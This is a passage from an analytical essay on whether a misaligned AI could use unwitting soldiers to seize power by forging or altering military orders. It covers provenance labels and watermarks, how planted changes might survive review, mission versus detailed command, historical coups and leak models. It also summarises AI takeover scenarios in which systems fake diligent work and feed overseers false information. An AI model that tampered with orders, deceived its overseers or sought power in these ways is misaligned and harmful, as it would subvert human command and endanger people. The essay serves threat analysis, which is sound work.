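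If someone later asks who decided that the trucks should stop outside the parliament, the captain may honestly think the major added that instruction, and the major may honestly think it was in the captain's text. Either model could have introduced it.

The commander is also unlikely to know whether an AI wrote the order. DeLaCerda (2024) notes in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* that the person who signs a military document usually didn't draft it. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), who has done staff work at the Pentagon and the White House, warns that an agency that automates too much could lose its chain of human accountability.

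### Labels, logs, signed records and watermarks

A document's provenance is the record of who or what produced it and how it changed. The simplest way to preserve some of that record is to label the document. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) told users that they "should label" any document made wholly or partly with generative AI. That December, the U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made users responsible for doing so. Both services let users decide whether to add a citation as well.

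DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, proposed stricter rules for his service. Writers would disclose that they had used AI, confirm that a person had checked the generated text, and cite each generated passage. The citations matter most for tracing an order, because a label on a forty-page document doesn't identify which sentence came from a machine. Two million people used the platform in a week, so the label might also appear on nearly everything, from leave rosters to orders, and readers would stop noticing it.

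Software at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps for the US government, automatically adds a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) to products made without human involvement. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, explained in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the border shows whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product or did both. He wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. The method suits an agency that controls the whole process, but it would be harder to apply to an order that five officers had assembled from the output of two chatbots and their own notes.

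Three other methods record more than a label does. A version log lists every change to a document and the account that made it. Signed metadata, attached to a file, identifies the software that produced the file and includes a digital signature to reveal tampering. A watermark is a pattern in the choice of words.

| Method | If a clerk retypes the text | If an officer briefs it aloud |
|---|---|---|
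| Label | Disappears unless the clerk copies it | Disappears unless the officer mentions it |
| Version log | Names the clerk as the author in the new document | Covers only the written order |
| Signed metadata | Stays with the old file | Stays with the old file |
| Watermark | Survives in a long passage copied exactly | Disappears once the officer uses his own words |

A watermark is the only one of these contained in the words themselves. In a simple version, the software secretly splits its vocabulary into two halves before choosing each word, and favours one half. About half the words in ordinary text come from the favoured halves, or about 100 in a 200-word passage. If watermarking raised that share to three quarters, the passage would contain about 150, which would almost never happen by chance.

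A single sentence is too short for a watermark to be detected reliably. A watermarked sentence of twelve words would contain about nine that the watermark favours, instead of the usual six, but about 7 per cent of twelve-word sentences written by people also contain nine or more. In an order of 500 such sentences, about 36 would be wrongly flagged as machine-written. Military orders also use set phrases, which weaken the watermark by leaving the software fewer words to choose from.

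The absence of a label, metadata or watermark is even weaker evidence of who wrote an order, because a person may have written all of it or retyped a model's text.

### Could a small change survive review?

A planted change can look ordinary. Orders often give a unit's position as an eight-digit map reference, and changing the second digit by one moves the unit a kilometre. A reviewer reading for sense would miss it. If he plotted the position on a map and noticed the error, he would probably assume it was a typo, correct it and look no further into it.

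Reviewers also tend to check what they know. A lawyer looks for unlawful tasks and a supply officer checks fuel, and both can be right about their own parts while nobody compares the annexes with what the commander asked for. None of them sees a change made after the last review.

On the other hand, a seizure of power would need many changes that worked together. If each of ten changes had an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving review, all ten would survive only about 35 per cent of the time. That is a serious obstacle to an AI trying to assemble a plot this way. But on average nine would survive, and nine might be enough.

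More reviewers help only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose three officers read a draft, and each has an even chance of catching a planted sentence. If they work independently, all three miss it one time in eight. Now suppose each officer asks the same model to look for problems and reads only the passages it flags. If the model gives all three the same answer, they are no better than one reviewer and miss the sentence half the time. A misaligned model that wrote the sentence itself might never flag it.

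Real offices would fall somewhere between these cases. The Marine Corps notes that a model's output can vary for the same input, so three runs may catch a random slip that one run would miss. Repeated runs would help much less with a fault built into the model. A headquarters could draft with ChatGPT and check with Gemini, since GenAI.mil offers both. That should help, though models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses, and a second model can't compare the order with guidance the commander gave only in conversation.

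The best reviewer is therefore someone who heard the commander's guidance and reads the whole order without a machine's summary. There may soon be fewer such people. Richards and Arrington think that AI could make staffs smaller, and they want the cuts to fall on the people who produce information and largely spare those who coordinate it and answer for it. They warn that a headquarters with too little spare expertise may cope badly with the stress of combat. Such a headquarters would also have fewer people able to notice that an order contained an annex nobody had asked for.

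### Staffs have always drafted for commanders

Human staff officers can misuse their position too, as Stauffenberg did when he sent out orders in General Fromm's name. If an army can accept that risk, one can fairly ask why machine-written drafts should pose a greater one.

Language models might be easier to audit than staff officers. A chatbot's prompts and answers can be logged, while an officer who slips something into a draft leaves no record of his thinking. In *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), the U.S. Army told the owners of its AI systems to capture users' prompts and the resulting text in a form that auditors could trace. A log copied to several computers would also be harder to destroy than the papers Major Hal Knight burned, which showed where bombs had fallen in Cambodia.

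Federal records law is less demanding. The National Archives advised agencies in August 2026 that using AI does not by itself create a federal record, as Government Executive (2026) reported. Whether material counts as a record depends on factors such as whether an agency relied on it for a decision or circulated it. A draft that became an order would probably qualify, but an officer's discarded attempts might not, even though they could be the best evidence of how a sentence got into the order. Under National Archives guidance, material held only on an outside company's platform also does not necessarily count as received by the agency.

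Models also differ from human staffs in scale. A disloyal staff officer works in one headquarters and has to recruit accomplices in the others. A few models already serve two million people across the department, so a flaw or a hidden goal in one of them could affect drafts in hundreds of headquarters on the same day. Scale would also help investigators, who could search all the logs for the same pattern. The logs would have to be kept where the model could not alter them, and searched before the troops moved.

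A log helps a soldier who doubts an order only if he can get an answer from it quickly. A captain who called brigade headquarters about a planted sentence might learn in time that nobody had requested it. A sergeant who had only heard the order read aloud might not remember the sentence well enough to ask about it.

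## Does telling soldiers the purpose of an order protect them from false ones?

Soldiers who know the purpose of an operation are more likely to notice a false order that works against it, even if they can't find out who wrote the order. Most Western armies want their commanders to explain this purpose. But if a forger supplies a false purpose too, soldiers trained to work out for themselves how to achieve a commander's purpose may end up helping the forger.

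### Mission command and detailed command

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result he wants, but leaves the method to them. The idea comes from Prussian army reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and so needed authority to depart from the plan. The Germans called this Auftragstaktik and wrote it into their regulations in 1888. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Auftragstaktik Mission Command* explains that the Auftrag is the purpose and objective, or the answer to "What should one do?"

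Under detailed command, a commander tells subordinates what to do and how to do it, and leaves them little room to depart from those instructions. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of a US Marine Corps manual, describes a system in which information travels up to a single decision-maker, who sends down explicit orders that subordinates must strictly obey. This makes the system slow to react. According to the chapter, organisations whose members distrust each other tend to work this way.

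Armies demand both strict obedience and initiative. When the Germans invaded France in May 1940, some officers ignored their assigned routes through the Ardennes forest and disrupted the march. General von Kleist threatened offenders with death if the disruption got worse. Once the army reached the Meuse river, it expected its officers to use their initiative continuously.

A US Army order has five paragraphs, covering the situation, the mission, its execution, supplies and other support, and command and communications. The mission statement gives the reason for the unit's task. A separate passage, the commander's intent, gives the broader purpose, the most important tasks and the conditions that should exist at the end. Under the Army's manual, commanders should write this passage themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph and deliver it in person when possible. Soldiers two levels below the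 commander should be able to remember it. Field Marshal William Slim, a British commander in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of orders had gone out in his name but he had drafted only the intention.

### One convoy, two orders

Suppose a flood has cut off several villages east of a river, and an army brigade is sending them drinking water. A lieutenant commands ten of the trucks.

A soldier's order in the style of mission command might read, "Get drinking water to the eastern villages by noon on Thursday, so that nobody has to drink from the river. Keep the bridge clear for ambulances." The soldier chooses the route, the departure time and the fuel stop.

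A detailed order would tell him to leave the depot at 6:10, follow Route Amber, pass Checkpoint 3 at 7:40, refuel at the sawmill and unload at a certain school by 10:00. It might not mention the ambulances or why the villages need water.

Now someone with no authority over the trucks sends the lieutenant a message in the brigade's name, redirecting him to a stadium west of the river.

| Question | After the mission order | After the detailed order |
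|---|---|---|
| Does the new destination fit the purpose? | No, because the villages are in the east | He can only guess from his cargo |
| Do other units expect him? | He has few fixed arrangements to compare | The checkpoint and the fuel point have his times |
| Is anything missing from the message? | He would expect a reason | He would expect a route and times |
| Who might notice that he has gone the wrong way? | The brigade, if he reports what he plans to do | Checkpoint 3, when he fails to arrive |

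A better forger would add that the villagers have moved to the stadium and need water there by noon. The new destination would then fit the purpose the lieutenant already knows. He would probably find a route, arrange fuel and talk his way past any police officer who stopped him, without further help from the forger.

To deceive the recipient with a detailed order, the forger would have to provide those arrangements himself. If the order contains eight details and he has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, he has only about a 17 per cent chance of getting them all right. Mistakes expose him only if somebody compares the order with other units' plans, but staff at a fuel point who aren't expecting ten trucks may well ask questions.

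This protection mostly disappears if the forger can alter a genuine order before it goes out. He only has to replace the school with the stadium, because the real staff have already supplied the other seven particulars. An AI system that drafts orders for a headquarters could do the same, and could also easily fill in hundreds of matching details. Detailed orders are therefore a better defence against an outsider than against a tampered or misaligned system inside the headquarters. A lieutenant who had heard the purpose from his commander would be more likely to question the changed line.

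### How knowing the purpose exposes a false order

An order without a reason looks odd in an army that normally gives reasons. Hara, the guardsman at the Tokyo bridge, did not serve in such an army. The US Army's manual tells commanders to particularly emphasize the "why" when they assign tasks. If they did this in practice, a sergeant who received an unexplained order to close a bridge would have a legitimate reason to ask why.

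Soldiers can also compare the purposes given at different levels of command. In US doctrine, each commander's intent has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. A company commander who has heard his brigade commander's intent can notice that an order from his battalion doesn't serve it. This works against an impostor in the middle of the chain of command. It would not have worked in Tokyo, where the plotters forged an order from the head of the division.

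Under mission command, subordinates are also supposed to tell their commander what they intend to do, and then do it unless the commander forbids it. The Army's manual gives an example from the American Civil War. In a letter on 4 April 1864, General Ulysses S. Grant told General William T. Sherman to break up a Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent one on 10 April, restating the aim in his own words. If someone had forged Grant's letter, Grant would have found out from Sherman's reply, as long as it reached him.

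Such a reply, like reading an order back aloud, could also alert a commander to a sentence he had signed without reading, but only if he is listening. Under the American rule, a subordinate who hears nothing back goes ahead, so if a forger has cut the telephone line, the subordinate will act as though the commander had approved.

Finally, mission command lets a soldier act on what he discovers. If the lieutenant reaches the stadium and finds it empty, he can turn round and take the water east without waiting for permission, because the purpose was to supply the villagers. When he can't reach his commander, the manual requires him to depart from orders that no longer suit the situation. Someone trained in strict obedience would be more likely to unload the water and wait for instructions.

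This freedom lets soldiers choose the method but not the purpose, so it doesn't help a soldier who thinks the purpose is wrong. The German army of 1940 practised Auftragstaktik, or leading by mission, in the service of Hitler's conquests. Its postwar successor tried to teach soldiers to question the purpose as well. *What's the Matter with Innere Führung* (2016), an article on the modern German army's leadership philosophy, describes how the army combined leading by mission with "thoughtful obedience" and treated the resistance against Nazism as part of its own tradition. The article describes what the army set out to teach, which is weaker evidence than a record of German soldiers questioning a real order.

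### How it helps a forger

A paragraph is much easier to forge than a forty-page plan. Slim's intentions might have been hard to imitate because he wrote them himself, but many commanders don't write their own. CIMSEC's *Put the Commander back in Commander’s Intent* criticizes staffs for writing statements of intent out of stock terms such as "end state" and "acceptable level of risk". If so, a forger doesn't need to know how a particular general thinks, because the general's real statement would read like everybody else's, in a style that a language model could easily imitate.

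The best protection against this is to deliver the intent face to face, as the manual recommends, because an AI system can't impersonate a general in person, though it could still have written what the real general says.

Soldiers trained in mission command can also do a great deal with little instruction. During the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, strong winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their landing zones at night. Small groups attacked whatever was near them, tore down communication lines and set up roadblocks without waiting to regroup. Some German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. The paratroopers' purpose was genuine, but soldiers who can act this independently could do the same for an impostor who gave them a believable purpose.

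Under mission command, subordinates also coordinate with each other, so whoever divides up an operation has less work to do in fitting the parts together. Two captains who both believe they are protecting a city from terrorists can agree between themselves who will close which road.

US doctrine may make this worse. The manual says that a subordinate who is unsure whether to contact his commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, provided he stays within his commander's intent. This is sensible in battle, where the opportunity may vanish while he waits for an answer. But under the same rule, a false report that plotters are about to escape could lead him to act without checking. An army that wanted soldiers to check orders in its own capital would have to suspend the rule there.

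A stated purpose is also worth little when it is false, as Major Remer found after he had sealed off Berlin's government quarter.

### What armies do in practice

No published experiment seems to have sent false orders to soldiers under both styles of command and counted how many obeyed. The existing evidence covers whether soldiers understand real orders and fight well, so any conclusion about deception has to be inferred from it.

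Soldiers may not know the purpose of their orders as well as the manuals assume. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* reports a study of how commanders communicated their intent in four active-duty US combat battalions. He calls the findings sobering and writes that confusion remained even though commander's intent had been in doctrine for quite a while. An officer who has misunderstood his commander's intent may reject a genuine order because it seems to conflict with that intent, or accept a false one because it seems to fit.

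Many soldiers may never have experienced mission command. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's training command, said many in the Army found the idea "confusing or insincere", Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, large staffs in Iraq and Afghanistan oversaw units as small as platoons with detailed orders. A platoon used to such orders would probably not be suspicious of a false one that gave an exact time and place but no reason.

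*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* cites observers who credited Ukraine's tactical superiority early in the war to mission command, and contrasts it with Russia's rigid detailed command. That may be right, but an army whose junior officers adapt quickly can fight better and still be just as easy to deceive about who sent an order.

### When machines plan faster than people can explain

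Better information tempts senior commanders to take back decisions from their subordinates. Wilbeck, then a US Army major, anticipated this in *Command in the Objective Force* (2002–03). Armies had adopted mission command largely because their forces had spread out too far for one person to see and direct. Wilbeck argued that if networks let a commander see the whole battlefield again, detailed command could sometimes work better, for example when many units had to coordinate closely. AI planning strengthens his case because software can now write the detailed instructions that once took a staff many hours.

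The danger to headquarters, however, favours decentralised command. Alexander Kott, an AI expert who has worked for the US Army, told Breaking Defense in 2024 that a command post of tents and antennas survives only minutes on the front in Ukraine. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research group, called Western systems fragile because they process information at a few central points, and thought AI could make them more robust. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues in a 2025 thesis, summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, that AI can support decentralised decisions by giving subordinate commanders the same up-to-date picture as their superiors.

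That shared picture is also a weakness, because an enemy can falsify it. Two US Army officers, Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, argue in the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* that armies will now have to deceive the enemy's AI as well as its commanders. One of their historical examples is the Allied deception before D-Day, which led German leaders to expect the main landing near Calais. German reserves followed genuine orders to wait there for an attack that never came.

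A rigid, centralised army therefore seems more exposed, because an enemy who deceives the few people at the top also deceives everyone who must obey them. This goes further than Askew and Salinas's essay, which doesn't compare styles of command. It is plausible where local commanders can see that headquarters has the situation wrong and are free to act on what they see. But if every battalion relies on the same AI system for its picture of the situation, their commanders could all make the same mistake at once, even if they decide independently.

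A centralised army can also train its people to doubt their machines. China's army, which most outsiders regard as highly centralised, is drilling its teams to spot when their systems are wrong, according to Singer and Graham (2025) in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*. However, a Chinese operator who spots an error may not be able to safely contradict an order based on it.

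War may become so fast that the commander's intent is the only part of an order a person has time to write. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects AI to entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars, and argues that this makes clear intent more important. He says AI-enabled systems already helped the United States plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. That is about one every four minutes, too many for any commander to explain the purpose of each.

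A general might instead write one paragraph and have software turn it into several hundred detailed orders. The soldiers would then be working under detailed command, whatever the doctrine called it. They could still compare their tasks with the general's paragraph, but only if it reached them through a channel independent of the software. If the lieutenant got both his route and its purpose from the same software, he would have nothing to check the route against.

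## How long could an army be deceived?

Soldiers who have carried out a false order can still change sides when they learn the truth, so it matters a great deal how long the deception lasts. In four well-known attempts to take or keep power by force, it lasted only hours. But Operation Menu, the secret bombing of Cambodia, went on for fourteen months, and the public did not learn of it for another three years.

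| Case | What the leaders claimed | How long the claim held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, July 1944 | Hitler was dead or dying | About three hours for the guard battalion | Hitler telephoned |
| Tokyo, August 1945 | The Guards' commander had ordered the palace closed | About six hours | A general from outside the division arrived |
| Turkey, July 2016 | There was a terrorist threat, or an exercise | A few hours | The president spoke on television and crowds came out |
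| South Korea, December 2024 | "Anti-state forces" made martial law necessary | About six hours | Parliament voted against it and the president gave way |
| Operation Menu, 1969–70 | The bombs had fallen in South Vietnam | Fourteen months, then three more years of secrecy | An officer wrote to a senator |

The leaders of the four short attempts had to act in public. They closed streets, stopped ministers or sent troops to a parliament, and they had to give a reason that would withstand immediate scrutiny. In each case, someone powerful knew the reason was false or disputed it, and had a strong motive to say so right away.

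Nobody had that motive during Menu. The order really came from the president, and the commanders who could have contradicted the false reports had approved the raids. The senators who would have objected did not know about the raids.

The table probably makes coup leaders' lies look more fragile than they are, because all four attempts in it failed. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, and about half succeeded.

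### A contest over what officers expect

Naunihal Singh's theory, which Forethought uses to explain how a minority of soldiers can win, also explains why some lies need to last only a short time. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). They backed the side they thought would win, partly to keep their own men alive. Older accounts instead treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger and better-organised side wins, or as an election among officers, who back the side they prefer.

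Singh models this with a game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose an officer who prefers the government values winning with the government at 10, winning with the coup at 6, and being on the losing side at 0. If he thinks the coup has a chance q of winning, backing it is worth 6q to him and backing the government is worth 10(1 − q). The coup becomes the better choice once q is above 62.5 per cent. He will then join a coup he dislikes, which gives the next officer one more reason to do the same.

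This is why coup plotters fight for broadcasting stations. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable", and that its leaders should announce that they have already succeeded. He calls this "making a fact". Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book *Seizing Power*, describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup.

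A false claim that the army has joined a coup can become true if enough officers believe it, and then there is no lie left to expose. The Valkyrie conspirators were in a worse position because they claimed that Hitler was dead, and that could not become true however many officers believed it.

The bluff can work even on officers who recognize it. Richard Ngo's *Power Lies Trembling* explains that an officer who expects his colleagues to believe the broadcast has the same reason to go along as one who believes it himself. A broadcast is more effective than a private message because each officer knows that the others have heard it too.

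Governments can also bluff. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup surrounded Boris Yeltsin in the Russian parliament with far stronger forces. Yeltsin's side spread false reports that large numbers of soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the assault, and the coup failed within three days.

Critics think Singh overstates the importance of seizing broadcasters. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that the Turkish plotters got into both the state broadcaster and CNN Türk and still lost. Singh answers that they looked unsure of themselves because they had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement. They also couldn't hold the stations. According to BOOM's *Turkey struggles to make sense of a surreal failed coup d’état*, the same newsreader announced a few hours later that civilians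 were back in control. President Erdoğan, meanwhile, had addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. Orbach concludes that in a country with so many channels, capturing one no longer decides whether a coup succeeds.

Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and that elsewhere officers' beliefs mattered more. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders were starting to think the revolt would succeed. Then the emperor ordered the army to put it down, and nobody important could go on supporting it. Controlling what officers think of each other's plans may therefore not be enough for a deceiver if one person's word can override it.

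### Algiers, April 1961

On the night of Friday 21 April 1961, four French generals used a regiment of paratroopers to take over Algiers, to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. France had about 500,000 soldiers in the colony, and many did not know at first whom to support. The rebels took over all the colony's radio stations and newspapers, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories of unarmed resistance.

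The rebels stopped news from leaving Algeria but could not keep it from coming in. In a report printed in Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007), the Swiss consul says that Radio Algiers was silent on Saturday morning and that he soon learned from a station in mainland France that the city had changed hands. When he tried to tell his government, he found that consulates could no longer telephone, telegraph or post anything out of Algeria.

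On Sunday evening de Gaulle appeared in uniform and forbade every French citizen, and soldiers above all, to carry out the rebels' orders. Radio Monte-Carlo, which reached Algeria, repeated the speech every hour. Conscripts heard it on transistor radios, which had become common in France only in the previous two years or so. Brazzoduro, in *Le transistor pendant la guerre d’Algérie* (roughly, "The Transistor Radio during the Algerian War"), explains that these sets ran for up to six months on ordinary torch batteries and that soldiers sometimes pooled their money to buy one. The army's own newspaper for troops in North Africa had run special offers on them.

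Most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks. Others lost orders on purpose or slowed communications. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter aircraft out of Algeria, and some of those who remained pretended their planes had broken down. The coup collapsed on Tuesday night, two days after the speech.

France's information minister called this a victory of the transistors. Brazzoduro finds the phrase excessive but telling, and there were certainly other causes. The rebels had found little support among other generals, and a blockade from the mainland was about to leave them short of fuel. The conscripts mostly wanted to go home and had little reason to fight for the colony, though the rebels had tried to win them over by promising shorter service.

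These soldiers also differed from Hara's company in Tokyo because the generals had openly announced their rebellion. De Gaulle had to tell the conscripts that disobedience was lawful, in a way that let each of them know the others had heard, but he had no forgery to expose. His broadcasts helped soldiers refuse orders, but when he called on loyal troops on Tuesday evening to fire on the rebels, who were also French soldiers, none did.

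### Leaks

Nobody can end a hidden operation like Menu by broadcasting a correction until someone who knows about it talks. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of such leaks to test theories such as the faked Moon landing. He supposes that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in a year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that somebody does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Treating that figure as the average number of leaks a year, he gets the chance of exposure within t years:

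1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

To estimate p, Grimes worked backwards from three scandals. His lowest figure, 4.09 in a million, comes from the internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. It assumes that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about the programme for six years. Far fewer probably did, so the figure makes them look better at keeping secrets than they were. For 10,000 people over one year, the calculation goes like this:

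1. The chance that one person keeps the secret is 0.99999591.
2. The chance that all 10,000 keep it is that number to the power 10,000, or about 0.960.
3. The average number of leaks is therefore about 0.040 a year.
4. The chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−0.040), or about 4 per cent.

Over ten years the chance of a leak rises to 33 per cent. The highest of the three leak rates, 245 in a million, comes from a scandal over the FBI's forensic laboratory. At that rate, the chance is already 60 per cent after one year. Three exposed secrets are a poor basis for choosing between a one-year chance of 4 per cent and one of 60 per cent.

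The formula is also flawed for very large groups. It can never give more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, even if millions of people know the secret, because it uses a probability where it needs a count. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, changed the formula for groups that grow or shrink, but this flaw remained. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, measured time in weeks and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug-company employees would be 95 per cent likely to come out within 45 weeks. The yearly version, with nearly the same leak rate, gives about three years. For 10,000 people, the two versions give the same result.

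The model suits Menu reasonably well, because its navigators and radar crews knew something they could reveal. If 1,000 people knew the real targets, the chance of exposure in the four years and four months before the Pentagon admitted the raids would be less than 2 per cent at the low leak rate and 61 per cent at the high one. Major Knight did write to a senator, so the low rate may underestimate how often people reveal secrets, though a single case can't settle this.

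### Noticing, and being believed

Unwitting soldiers have no secret to leak. Hara didn't know the order was forged, so he could have talked freely to everyone who came to his bridge without exposing the forgery. With soldiers like him, exposure begins when someone notices a contradiction. Grimes's model does not count unwitting soldiers towards N, and it also leaves out exposure by outsiders, which is how the Tokyo deception ended.

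Suppose 10,000 soldiers are acting on a false order, and each has an independent chance of 0.01 per cent a day of noticing something that gives it away. The chance that nobody notices within a day is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one soldier notices is about 63 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly over the day, the chance that at least one notices in the first three hours is about 12 per cent.

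The figure of 0.01 per cent is invented, and the result also depends heavily on the assumption that each soldier notices independently. Soldiers in one company hear the same briefing and see the same street. If the 10,000 belonged to 100 companies, and each company noticed together or not at all, there would be only 100 separate chances of discovery, and the chance of discovery in a day would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But a single radio bulletin can alert everybody at once, so the risk will jump as soon as the operation becomes public.

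A soldier who notices the deception also has to convince someone who can act. If each soldier who noticed had a one-in-ten chance of convincing such a person, the chance of a useful warning within a day would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Superiors often ignore real warnings or do too little about them. In the FBI case that gave Grimes his highest leak rate, Frederic Whitehurst wrote his superiors hundreds of letters about bad forensic science, and they ignored him for years. In Algiers, police intelligence warned around midday on 21 April of a coup that night. The Swiss consul heard that the commander-in-chief took some precautions, which proved inadequate, and that most senior officials did not take the warning seriously enough.

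### What an AI could change

The Valkyrie conspirators told inconsistent stories. An AI system that handled a headquarters' messages could give the same false explanation to everyone who asked, at any hour, and remember what it had told each of them. If it also supplied the news summary and the map on the commander's screen, the commander would see the same false account in sources that seemed separate.

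An AI could also shorten the time between the order and the act. In 1944 most district headquarters were still decoding the conspirators' messages when the radio announced that Hitler had survived. The operation had started at around four, and the news came at about five. If readable orders had reached all seventeen districts within a minute of the start, their commanders would have had about an hour to act before the news, though some would have waited anyway.

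An AI would have a much harder time controlling channels it didn't run. A soldier outside a parliament may get a call from his sister, who is watching the building on television. His army can collect phones before an operation, and has a legitimate reason to, since a phone can reveal a unit's position. But it can't easily stop people in the street from talking to him, the way Turkish crowds talked to soldiers when they surrounded the tanks.

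Foreigners and other government bodies also have their own information. The generals in Algiers did not control Radio Monte-Carlo. The Dutch consul saw a military convoy heading for the city centre at one in the morning, six hours before his Swiss colleague noticed anything. The consuls later compared what they knew. Allied governments have embassies and satellites, and a country's police, navy and intelligence services may welcome a chance to show that the army has made a mistake. Silencing these sources gives people something else to notice, as in Algiers, where Radio Algiers' silence was one of the first signs that anything was wrong.

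Cloned voices weaken this protection, because a plotter can dismiss a true correction as a fake, as the Valkyrie conspirators tried to do with the radio news. If soldiers hear two recordings of their president giving opposite orders, many will probably do nothing until they know more.

Soldiers who do nothing help plotters only when the plot doesn't need them to act. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed men, mainly because other soldiers stood aside. Ngo writes that the government had made this more likely by broadcasting warnings about Rawlings and pleading with people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. In Algeria the generals needed a whole army to work for them, so conscripts who stayed in their barracks helped to defeat them. An AI that could only confuse soldiers would have a better chance with a plan like Rawlings's.

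### How long does an irreversible act take?

A three-hour deception is long enough for some purposes but not others. Major Remer's battalion needed only about an hour to set up its cordon. The rebels in Tokyo had about six hours to search the palace for the emperor's recording but did not find it.

At the invented rate used earlier, the chance that none of the 10,000 soldiers notices anything is about 92 per cent over two hours, but less than one in a million over two weeks. Someone would therefore be far less likely to keep soldiers deceived while he rewrote a constitution and replaced the courts than while they guarded a door for an evening.

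A deception that lasts only an evening can still do permanent harm. Soldiers who learn the truth can reopen a road or release a prisoner, but they can't bring back anyone they have killed. In Paris in July 1944, the army could still release the SS officers it had arrested, but it might have executed them if the deception had lasted a few more hours.

Killing the person best placed to contradict a deception can also prolong it, as General Mori's murder did in Tokyo. Orbach notes that Erdoğan could speak to Turkey because the plotters had failed to kill him. An army is harder to deceive for long if several people in different places have the authority to tell it that an order is false. On the Sunday evening of the Algiers putsch, Prime Minister Michel Debré went on the air after de Gaulle and repeated his appeal.

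## Would a misaligned AI need fighters who are loyal to it?

A misaligned AI might not need anyone who knows its plan and wants it to succeed, whereas a human conspirator needs at least a few such people. The AI would still need people to drive the trucks and guard the doors, but soldiers loyal to their president, captain or constitution could do that, as long as the orders came through people they already obey.

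How much an AI could achieve with soldiers who don't know they are following its orders depends on what it needs them to do. Getting them to guard a door for an evening is much easier than using them to run a country for years, or to keep millions of people at work until robots can replace them.

### Borrowing an institution

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term risks of AI, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity. He assumes that systems about as capable as people coordinate to overthrow humanity and asks whether they could win, leaving aside why they would try.

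His argument depends mainly on how many copies of the system could run. If training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The system's owner could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

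These copies would have no bodies, so they would need help. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit people through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, making the arrangement hard for the authorities to detect. The AIs could also use what he calls "fakery" to make their systems appear to a company's staff to be working hard for the company while the systems did something else.

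*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post from April 2023, tells a similar story. Its title refers to the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment while feeding technicians false information. In the story, an AI company depends on an AI adviser it doesn't understand. The adviser secretly copies itself into rival companies' systems, which everyone still believes are separate. Over several years it helps people automate their economies and armies. By the end, the experts who are supposed to monitor it see only false information on their screens.

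Neither work says much about deceiving soldiers, but the same reasoning applies to them. Armies and police forces are designed so that thousands of people will act on one person's decision. A police officer will arrest a driver because a database shows a warrant, without needing to feel any loyalty to the database. An AI that could influence the information or orders entering such an institution would be able to use people who already have weapons and vehicles and are used to obeying.

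The AI might not need to forge orders or show soldiers false information on their screens. Suppose a president's AI adviser falsely tells him for months that a neighbouring country is preparing to attack. He believes it and mobilises the army. Soldiers who checked where the order came from would not discover the deception, because the president really did give it.

In both works, however, robots eventually matter a great deal. Karnofsky's AIs use their human helpers partly to build or take over military equipment. In the 2023 post, robots have spread through the economy and the armed forces before the AI turns on people, and the post describes automating the economy as the hard part. Neither work shows that an AI could rule permanently through people who didn't know they were serving it.

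### How persuasive are current models?

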